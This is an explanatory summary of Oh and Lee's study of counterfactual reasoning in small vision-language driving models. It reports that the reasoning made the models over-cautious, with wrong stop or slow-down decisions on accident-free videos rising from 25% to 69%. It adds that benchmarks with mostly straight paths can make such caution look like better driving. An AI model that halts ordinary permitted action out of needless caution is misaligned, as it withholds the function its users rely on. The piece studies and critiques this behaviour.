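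Reasoning in words made most of the models more cautious. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it raised the share of correct answers from 21.7% to 45.7% on clips where the right decision was to stop, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% where the right decision was to keep going. On videos without accidents, the model's wrong decisions to stop or slow down rose from 25% to 69% of cases. Further training with rewards did not remove this tendency.

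The reasoning barely changed which parts of the image influenced the model's decisions. Oh and Lee mapped the image regions that influenced each word and measured how much they overlapped with the object that caused the accident. For Qwen's decisions, the overlap was 19.8% without the reasoning and 19.9% with it.

They then masked different parts of the video before the collision and counted how often Qwen changed its decision:

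| Masked part | Without counterfactual reasoning | With counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Object that caused the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared, but most of the models reacted about equally to all three masks. Oh and Lee conclude that the reasoning is a linguistic shortcut that makes decisions more cautious without improving the models' grasp of causes.

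Masking a piece of background changed about half of Qwen's decisions, which weakens the evidence from the masking test. As with object removal on Alpamayo 1, repeated runs on the unedited input would show how much of the change is random variation. The five models are also small, so larger driving models may behave differently.

Greater caution can even look like better driving on some benchmarks. Oh and Lee examined models trained on an existing driving dataset with counterfactual questions. With this training, the share of planned paths that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways fell from 8.9% to 3.1%. On scenes where the recorded driver moved left, the share fell from 29.5% to 11.2%. Most recorded paths in the dataset are straight, so a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error.
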